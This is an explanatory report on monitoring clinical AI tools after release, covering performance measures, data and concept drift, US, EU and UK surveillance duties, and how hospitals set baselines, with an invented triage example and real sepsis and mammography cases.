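# Monitoring clinical AI tools after release when the patient population changes

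## Clinical AI tools and the figures used to judge them

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a learned model to give a score, alert or recommendation about a patient, whether or not the law counts it as a medical device. Developers fit the model to the records or images of past patients, and hospitals then use it for years on new ones. Monitoring means checking that the output is still right over that time. In practice, hospitals and manufacturers compare the tool's recommendation rates and performance figures with a baseline from an earlier period. These figures depend on the patients as well as the tool, so a change in the patients can look like a fault in the tool or hide one.

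Most of the tools that US regulators have authorized read images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the end of 2025, including 331 that year. Radiology made up 77.5% of authorizations from 2023 to 2025. One of these tools might take a mammogram and return a suspicion score or a recommendation to call the woman back for more tests.

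Deterioration scores use the patient's record instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke's Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* (2026) describes one in use across a health system's 16 campuses. The Deterioration Index, made by the records company Epic, combines heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and other measurements into a score from 0 to 100. When a patient's score goes above 60, an alert goes to a remote centre where a nurse monitors every patient. Sepsis scores are similar but cover only sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. According to ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict inpatients' risks.

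Triage tools sort patients by urgency when they arrive or first ask for help. Emergency staff already do this with standard scales such as the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System, which *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026) reviews alongside the newer software. Language-model assistants draft notes, summarize records and answer questions. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic records in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Free text is hard to mark right or wrong, so whoever monitors an assistant must first choose something to count, such as summaries that leave out an allergy.

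### A triage tool and its baseline quarter

The following example and its figures are invented. An emergency department uses a tool that marks each arriving patient "urgent" or "routine". In the baseline quarter, the tool assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 8,000 are under 65 and 2,000 are 65 or over. Critically ill patients make up 2% of the younger group and 10% of the older group.

To judge whether the tool was right, someone has to find out who was critically ill. The reference outcome is the best available finding of what was wrong with the patient or what happened next. Suppose for now that the department has a correct reference outcome for all 10,000 people, although no real department could count on that.

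Among the younger patients, 160 are critically ill. The tool marks 90% of them urgent, which makes 144, and the other 16 get a routine mark. It gives the correct routine mark to 90% of the 7,840 who are not critically ill, leaving 784 false alarms. The tool does worse with older patients. It marks 75% of the 200 critically ill urgent (150 caught, 50 missed) and gives a routine mark to only 70% of the remaining 1,800, so there are 540 false alarms. Adding the two groups together gives a two-by-two table:

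| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 294 (true positives) | 1,324 (false positives) | 1,618 |
| Marked routine | 66 (false negatives) | 8,316 (true negatives) | 8,382 |
| Total | 360 | 9,640 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the tool flags, here 294 out of 360, or 81.7%. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness that it leaves unflagged, here 8,316 out of 9,640, or 86.3%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 294 out of 1,618, or 18.2%. The simplest figure is the share of patients marked urgent, here 16.2%. This figure needs no reference outcome, so the department can calculate it the same day.

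People confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, which has the same numerator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish them by direction. Sensitivity and specificity are worked out backward from the outcome, which nobody knows while the patient is still in the waiting room, whereas positive predictive value is worked out forward from the flag. A nurse seeing a flagged patient wants the positive predictive value, which here means that about one flagged patient in five or six is critically ill. Counts can't settle whether that is good enough, because it depends on how the harm of missing a patient compares with the harm of a false alarm.

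Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these. The tool classifies 8,610 of the 10,000 patients correctly, or 86.1%. A rule that marked every patient routine would classify 96.4% correctly but miss all 360 who were critically ill. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) give the same warning about rare diseases in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

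In triage, the two errors are called under-triage and over-triage. Under-triage means ranking a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, and over-triage means ranking them as more urgent. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (2025) explains that under-triage delays treatment, while over-triage draws attention away from people who need it more. The invented department has 66 cases of under-triage and 1,324 of over-triage. The 66 cases are 18.3% of the critically ill patients, 0.8% of the patients marked routine and 0.7% of all patients, and any of these figures could be called "the under-triage rate". Definitions of under-triage also vary. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% across studies, and suggests that the study with the lowest rate may have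 used a stricter definition, limited to errors that could do harm.

The totals also cover up a large difference between the age groups:

| | Under 65 | 65 or over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Critically ill | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| Critically ill, marked urgent | 144 | 150 | 294 |
| Critically ill, marked routine | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| False alarms | 784 | 540 | 1,324 |
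| Share marked urgent | 11.6% | 34.5% | 16.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% | 81.7% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% | 86.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 21.7% | 18.2% |

Patients aged 65 or over make up a fifth of attendances but three quarters of the missed patients. The overall sensitivity of 81.7% is an average that matches neither age group's sensitivity, and a different mix of ages would change it even if the tool stayed the same.

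### Scores, AUC and calibration

Most tools produce a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which the score becomes a flag, like the 60 at St. Luke's. Each threshold has its own two-by-two table. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms.

Van Calster and colleagues judge the scores using a real model, ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and missed 20 cancers, giving a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64%.

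The AUC, or c-statistic, covers all possible thresholds at once. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the illness gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The ADNEX data included 434 women with cancer and 460 without, which makes 199,640 possible pairs. The AUC was 0.91, meaning that the woman with cancer had the higher score in about 91% of those pairs. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.

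Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If 100 patients each get a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should turn out to be ill. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. The AUC did not reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every ADNEX prediction by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91 but put every woman below the 10% threshold.

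### What can change after release

A test before release produces these figures once, for one set of patients. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call even a good external test a snapshot, because patients and ways of measuring them differ from place to place and change over time. They cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike, which makes it harder for any model to rank them.

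The results of even a very large test can go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past screening examinations from the UK, followed by a run at 12 London sites where it did not affect anyone's care. The team had chosen the threshold using images from 2016. In 2023 that threshold led the system to recommend recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and new data, so the system was still ranking the women as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited them and the team had to reset it after about two weeks.

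Several different things can go wrong here, or simply change, and they call for different responses.

A tool's case mix is the make-up of the patients on whom staff use it, such as their ages, their illnesses and how severe those illnesses are. A case-mix shift is a change in who the patients are, while similar patients still have the same risks and signs. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) gives the example of heart disease, for which a specialist hospital treats more high-risk patients than a general practitioner does. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital populations within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, while the share of them setting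 off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of that rise comes from the smaller denominator, but the daily number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363. We cannot tell from the counts alone how many of the extra alerts were right, or how much of the rise came from a sicker set of patients and how much from the effects of a new disease, which would be more than a case-mix shift.

A tool's inputs may change even when the patients do not. In the British mammography data, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model by the same manufacturer. The two scanners imaged different women, so the comparison is imperfect. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026), which covered 498 machines in the UK, found that settings differed between machines and that software versions changed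 over time. New equipment does not always matter, however. When two hospitals in the Toronto area switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) detected no shift in the data.

Data drift is the usual name for a change over time in the inputs a tool receives, whether or not its performance changes. The term covers both older patients and new scanners, because both alter the inputs. Causes of drift can pose very different problems for a hospital, which can repair a faulty laboratory feed but still has to treat a population that has grown older.

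Concept drift is a change in how the inputs x relate to the outcome y, written P(y|x), so that the same inputs now mean a different risk. Data drift is a change in the inputs themselves, P(x). EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is an example of concept drift. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe British and Irish data on 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011, in which the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The patients had also become older, and more of them had recently had a heart attack, but those changes alone should have raised deaths along with the predictions. The most likely explanation for the widening gap is that surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved, so that a patient with the same characteristics was now less likely to die.

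Sometimes the tool itself changes. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the commercial mammography reader Transpara on the same 117,709 examinations, so any difference in scores came from the software. The old version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the new one to 93.5%. But among women whom radiologists had recalled and who turned out not to have cancer, the share with the top score also rose, from 25.2% to 31.4%. Language-model assistants change more often, and Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University, in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, gives their frequent revisions as a reason to monitor them continually.

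The last kind of change is in how staff use the tool, and it can make a good tool look bad. St. Luke's reports that cardiac arrests fell by 34% between 2022 and 2024 and credits the Deterioration Index with part of the fall. If that is right, some patients scored above 60, got help and so avoided an arrest. A two-by-two table counts each of them as a false alarm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the help. Dolin and colleagues class such feedback loops as concept drift, which is statistically reasonable because the same inputs now lead to fewer bad outcomes. For monitoring, it is better to separate these loops from other concept drift, because the patients' risk without treatment may not have changed.

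Any of these can produce performance drift, a change over time in how often a tool is right, but whether anyone notices depends on the measure used. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) followed a model that uses emergency triage data to predict who will need admission. Its AUC improved slightly, from 0.860 in the 2016–2017 training data to an average of 0.875 over the following six years, but its average daily error in predicting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 understates the error to expect on new patients because it comes from the training data, but a manager planning beds with the later predictions would still have been off by several beds on a typical day.

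At baseline, the tool in the invented emergency department marks 16.2% of patients urgent, with a sensitivity of 81.7%, a specificity of 86.3% and a positive predictive value of 18.2%. If these figures differ next year, the department will need to find out what has changed.

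## Who must monitor and what the rules require

If the invented department's figures differ next year, someone has to notice and find out why. In the US, the EU and the UK, the manufacturer is legally responsible for most of that work. Post-market surveillance is the legal duty to collect and review evidence on a medical device after it goes on sale, so it covers a clinical AI tool only if the tool counts as a medical device. Hospitals have to report some kinds of harm, but few rules require them to track how often a tool is right.

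| | Manufacturer must | Hospital must | Only advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions; manage risk under a quality system | Report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused | For most devices, a plan to monitor performance |
| EU | Run a surveillance system for each device; report serious incidents and rising trends | Follow national reporting rules; monitor tools and keep logs once the AI Act's duties apply | Shared performance data, with a review every 6 to 12 months |
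| UK | Much the same as in the EU | In England, manage the clinical risks of health software | Report incidents to the regulator |

### United States

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would likely cause one if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, but only five if they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, according to Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but not malfunctions. So if a hospital notices a tool's alerts getting worse but no patient has been seriously harmed, these rules don't require it to tell anyone.

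Monitoring performance after release is mostly recommended rather than required. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), the FDA writes that manufacturers "must" manage risk and report harm, because regulations already require it, but that they "should" have a plan for monitoring performance. Under such a plan, the manufacturer would look for changes in the patients, in how common the disease is, in the input data and in how staff use the device. The manufacturer would also set out how it would correct the device and tell hospitals what it had found.

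Whether the FDA can require a monitoring plan depends on how the device reaches the market. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For these devices, the FDA generally requires a monitoring plan only if the rules for that type of device include one. When the FDA authorizes a new type of device through the De Novo route, it can include a monitoring requirement in the rules for that type. For the highest-risk devices, which need full premarket approval, it can make monitoring a condition of approval.

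The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and even the final version will be a recommendation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it as a second-tier priority. The agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), so it now aims to finish the guidance by the end of September 2027.

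RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a 2025 FDA request for comment on how to monitor real-world performance. The request covered six areas, including what to measure, where to find the data and what should trigger a closer look. It imposed no new duties, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that produce text or other open-ended output. One question it raises is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer did more monitoring afterwards. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists the kinds of monitoring under consideration: repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for declining performance. The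 reason for relying more on monitoring, according to Mondaq (2026), is that no test before release can fully assess a device whose output varies and whose underlying model another company may update. That is true, but accepting more uncertainty is only worthwhile if monitoring finds faults quickly, because the first patients bear that uncertainty.

The discussion paper does not change any policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Mondaq's legal analysis *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

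The FDA is also paying for some monitoring. On 3 December 2026, ECRI, a non-profit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will recruit US hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of performance data from the devices they use. It will publish the results in an online tool and test some devices in its own lab. If ECRI collects the 12 months of data after recruitment ends, the analysis cannot be complete before spring 2028. One year of data also covers only one winter, which makes it hard to tell a seasonal change from a lasting one.

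### Software outside device law

Some decision-support software is exempt from US device law. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating illness.
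- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as it meets the other conditions. Software that reads mammograms is a device because it analyses images. A program that suggests an antibiotic from the patient's record and shows the guideline behind the suggestion may not be a device. The invented triage tool would probably fail the last condition, since it gives a busy nurse a mark without reasons.

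The FDA does not monitor exempt software, so that job falls to hospitals and their suppliers. One federal rule requires developers of certified electronic records to supply "model cards" for predictive tools, which Babic and colleagues compare to nutrition labels. ASTP, the office responsible for that rule, proposed in December 2025 to drop the requirement. A second rule, against discrimination, has applied to these tools since May 2025. It requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Neither rule requires anyone to check whether a tool's sensitivity has fallen. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 that advises them to monitor AI tools.

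This matters most for generative AI. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used it in a regulated way, although many hospitals already had it in their electronic records. Covington points out that the August discussion paper does not settle which of these uses make software a device. Tools that hospitals build themselves are another problem. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb argues that these models should be regulated, but that the rules for commercial devices do not suit them.

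### European Union

EU law requires more of manufacturers. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main duties. Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer of every device to run a surveillance system that actively collects and reviews data on the device's quality, performance and safety. The system must be proportionate to the device's risk. Manufacturers must also report and investigate serious incidents, and keep collecting clinical data to confirm that the device works in ordinary use.

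Article 88 comes closest to requiring a comparison with a baseline. It covers incidents that are not serious enough to report individually. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in their frequency or severity above the foreseeable level if the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer specifies this foreseeable level in its technical documents, and it is in effect a baseline. The article gives no method for adjusting it when the patient population changes.

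The AI Act of 2024 adds duties specific to AI. Under Article 72, providers must systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. Article 26 requires hospitals, as "deployers" (the act's term for organizations that use an AI system), to follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the tool, watch its output, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. The invented department would need more than six months of logs to compare one winter with the next.

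These AI Act duties do not yet apply to medical devices and were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in 2026 both the Parliament and the member states' governments backed the 2028 date. A tool already on the market by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Under a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, most of these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

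In the meantime, the European Society of Radiology has made its own recommendations, which Cuocolo and colleagues present. A panel of 14 experts from the society's own committees voted on 13 draft statements and reached the required 75% agreement on 12. The panel wants manufacturers to give hospitals a platform showing continuously collected performance data next to the tool's baseline accuracy and its margin of error. Manufacturers would also review the data every 6 to 12 months and present the results to hospitals. Each hospital would have dedicated staff to collect data, so that monitoring did not depend on doctors volunteering. The plan leaves most of the work with manufacturers, but it would still be new to many radiologists. In a survey by the society, only 29% of those using AI devices considered themselves familiar with device regulation and post-market surveillance.

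### United Kingdom

New surveillance regulations took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The British rules are similar to the EU's. Both require manufacturers to have a surveillance plan for each device and to look for trends. In Great Britain, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within 15 days, or sooner after a death or when there is a serious threat to public health. The requirements are lightest for devices in the lowest risk class, which under British law still includes much diagnostic software.

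These regulations do not give hospitals a general duty to report. The MHRA asks staff to report problems through its Yellow Card scheme. In England, a separate NHS standard, DCB0160, requires health organizations to manage the clinical risks of the software they use, name a clinician in charge of safety, and keep a log of known hazards. It does not specify which performance figures to track.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend rules for AI in healthcare. The UK government has also proposed accepting the EU's CE mark indefinitely, so British surveillance would continue to cover many tools that only European bodies had assessed. In October 2026, US and UK regulators were still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

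### What incident reports miss

The duties that apply most widely concern incidents, and incident reports are good at exposing single failures. Babic and colleagues describe two reports about a system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely. In both cases, the system failed to send an emergency alert to the intended recipients. No patient was seriously harmed, but the reports show what went wrong and why a similar failure could kill a patient.

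A wrong prediction is harder to report because one patient's outcome can't show that the device's risk estimates are wrong. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's risk of a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out not to have the disease, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five patients with an 80% risk will be healthy. But if the device gives an 80% risk to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong.

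The same is true of the invented triage tool. In the baseline quarter it marks 66 critically ill patients as routine, or about five a week. Suppose its sensitivity among patients aged 65 or over then falls from 75% to 65%. It now misses 70 of the 200 critically ill older patients instead of 50, which raises the total to 86, or between six and seven a week. The extra patients look like the ones the tool was already missing, and different doctors see them on different shifts. Even if staff reported every missed patient, the reports would not show how many patients the tool had assessed, or whether the number missed had risen only because the department had treated more older people.

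In practice, staff report very little. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports about AI devices in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023, and just two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. They warn that this may only reflect careful reporting by the two manufacturers. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, so it would be hard to link a cluster of reports to one hospital or to a change in its patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had any reported adverse events after release. The other devices may be safe, or they may have faults of a kind that nobody reports. For example, doctors who find a tool useless may just stop looking at it.

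In August 2026, ECRI began accepting reports of AI problems through its own voluntary reporting network. The network takes reports about any AI tool used in patient care, including tools that device law doesn't cover, and ECRI staff investigate each report. This will bring in cases that MAUDE misses, but a count of voluntary reports still can't give an error rate.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA a report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or the conditions of use have changed. These reports would tell the regulator about changes in the patients that manufacturers already know about, but someone would still have to monitor the patients and the results to detect other changes.

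### How common monitoring is

Dolin and colleagues give the most quoted figure on monitoring, that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a post-deployment surveillance plan. It appears to come from a review of 692 devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which 9.0% of the approvals "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance". A surveillance plan need not include a prospective study, so the original finding is narrower than the version people repeat. The review also covered only what the approvals disclosed, and the FDA does not usually require a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices. Some manufacturers of the other 91% may well monitor their tools without saying so in public. The figure is good evidence that outsiders can't check whether most tools are monitored, but it does not measure how many manufacturers monitor them.

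Evidence from before release is also limited. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed the AI devices that the FDA had authorized up to 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. The true number is probably higher, because the team relied on links in the FDA's public summaries and would have missed any trial a manufacturer had left out. Twenty-eight of the trials mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome, and three mainly measured how patients fared, such as whether they died or had a serious complication. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for subgroups such as age or sex. Without such results, a hospital whose patients are older than those in the trial has little idea how well the device will perform.

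There is less evidence about what happens inside hospitals. ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The 35% may be the most useful result, because knowing about such errors is part of these respondents' jobs. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they do not show how often the tools were wrong. The survey covered many kinds of tool, and respondents most often encountered software that drafts notes from conversations with patients.

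### The dispute over who should do the work

The FDA's 2025 request for comment drew more than 100 replies, and MedTech Dive found that they disagreed about who should monitor. Hospital and medical groups wanted more monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. Manufacturers did not want new requirements for every device. Patients wanted stronger reporting, and one patient group asked the FDA to count burdens such as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about a changed care plan.

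AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that quality rules already cover surveillance and that no single method suits every AI device. Another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, said that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves after release, may carry less risk and may not need monitoring. This argument is weak because a locked model can still go out of date, as EuroSCORE did when heart surgery improved.

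Manufacturers have a better argument: they lack access to most of the information they would need. The hospital holds the later test results and diagnoses, buys the scanners and decides which patients the tool assesses. The FDA accepts in its draft guidance that manufacturers cannot completely control the places where their devices are used. If a hospital changes its laboratory feed without telling the manufacturer, it is hard to blame the manufacturer for not noticing.

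The hospitals' case is partly about money and staff. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some hospitals, particularly small rural ones, may not have the people to monitor AI, and that hospitals struggle to find flaws in a model when they can't see how it works. A manufacturer could also find a small fault much sooner than any one hospital by pooling data from its customers. The invented department has 360 critically ill patients in a quarter, whereas a manufacturer with 20 customers like it could draw on 7,200 if they all sent in their results, and would only have to do the analysis once. But pooling the data would hide a fault at a single hospital, so the manufacturer would need to look at each site separately as well.

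Vendors and hospitals have little reason to publish bad figures about tools they sell or have paid for, which is the best argument for an independent body. Such a body could use the same measures for competing products and tell whether a problem was confined to one hospital. ECRI says hospitals lack a consistent way to know whether their AI tools are working as intended, and its FDA contract is an attempt to provide one. ECRI has an interest in this argument, since evaluating devices is its business. It will also depend on hospitals that volunteer, which may be better equipped than the rest. The number of devices is another difficulty, since the FDA has now authorized more than 1,600 that use AI.

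*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and system stability while hospitals check that the tool is safe in their own workflow. This division is sensible, but someone also has to supply the reference outcomes, which for most tools only the hospital has. A small hospital could leave the statistics to the manufacturer or an independent body, but it would still have to find out which patients were really ill.

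## Setting the baseline

To tell whether a tool has got worse, a hospital needs a record of how well it worked before. To set that baseline, the hospital has to choose the data source and period, record who the patients were, fix the measures and subgroups, and write down how large a fall in performance would matter. It should do all of this before the first comparison, because once a figure has dropped, it is tempting to dismiss the drop as too small to matter.

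### Choosing the source

Baseline figures can come from the manufacturer's study, the hospital's past records, or silent running, which means running the tool on current patients without showing staff its output.

The manufacturer's study is the weakest choice of baseline, although it costs the hospital nothing. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 devices that analyse eye images and found 131 studies of them. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and 27% reported which version of the model they had tested. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether a published sensitivity applies to the software it has bought. Seven of the 36 devices had no peer-reviewed evidence.

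Epic's sepsis model is the best-known case of a developer's performance figure turning out wrong at another site. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version, based on three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Part of the gap in AUC came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes alone, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise.

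An average from other hospitals would not have been a much safer baseline. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the outside tests of the first version and got an AUC of 0.65, but the figures for nine hospitals in one network ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's own figure was more accurate for its Deterioration Index, the score in use at St. Luke's, with an average of 0.80 at its own sites and 0.79 in the outside tests. But individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of COVID-19 patients, to 0.85 at one hospital, so a manufacturer's figure can be accurate on average and still be far from the result at a particular hospital.

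In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which each hospital can fine-tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version at four US health systems, covering 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays), 7,401 of which involved sepsis. All four systems fine-tuned the model before switching it on for staff, and collected data from then on. The researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases, so that they could compare the other figures fairly.

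| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Months of data | 4 | 17 | 2 | 12 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

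The new version beat the old one at every site, but its performance still varied a lot between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Depending on the site, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

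The researchers think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that starts in hospital. The two sites with the lowest AUCs were specialist referral centres, whose patients stayed longer and tended to develop sepsis later. The AUCs may also be slightly too high because staff could see the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. However, sepsis rates did not rise after the switch.

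Past records avoid that problem if the tool was not in use at the time. They also let a hospital cover a whole year without waiting for one. But stored data may differ from live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from a Toronto children's hospital that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants will need surgery. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on past images to 0.50 on live patients, no better than chance, and it flagged every live patient's kidney. The live patients were younger and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The past images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs, and saving the live ones as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85.

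The team found this fault during silent running, before the model could affect anyone's care. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) explain that silent running can establish how accurate a tool is locally, whether it does worse for some groups, and how many alerts staff should expect, but not whether acting on the alerts helps patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that used silent-running results to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety case for the NHS standard DCB0160.

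A baseline from silent running has two limits. First, someone still has to establish each patient's true condition to check the tool's output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures like AUC, but far fewer described checking the output against the true condition of patients on site. No formal guidelines exist for running these trials. Second, the figures change when the tool goes live, because alerts that help staff prevent the outcome then count as false alarms. A hospital should therefore keep its silent baseline but calculate another from the first months of live use, because otherwise it may conclude that a useful tool is failing.

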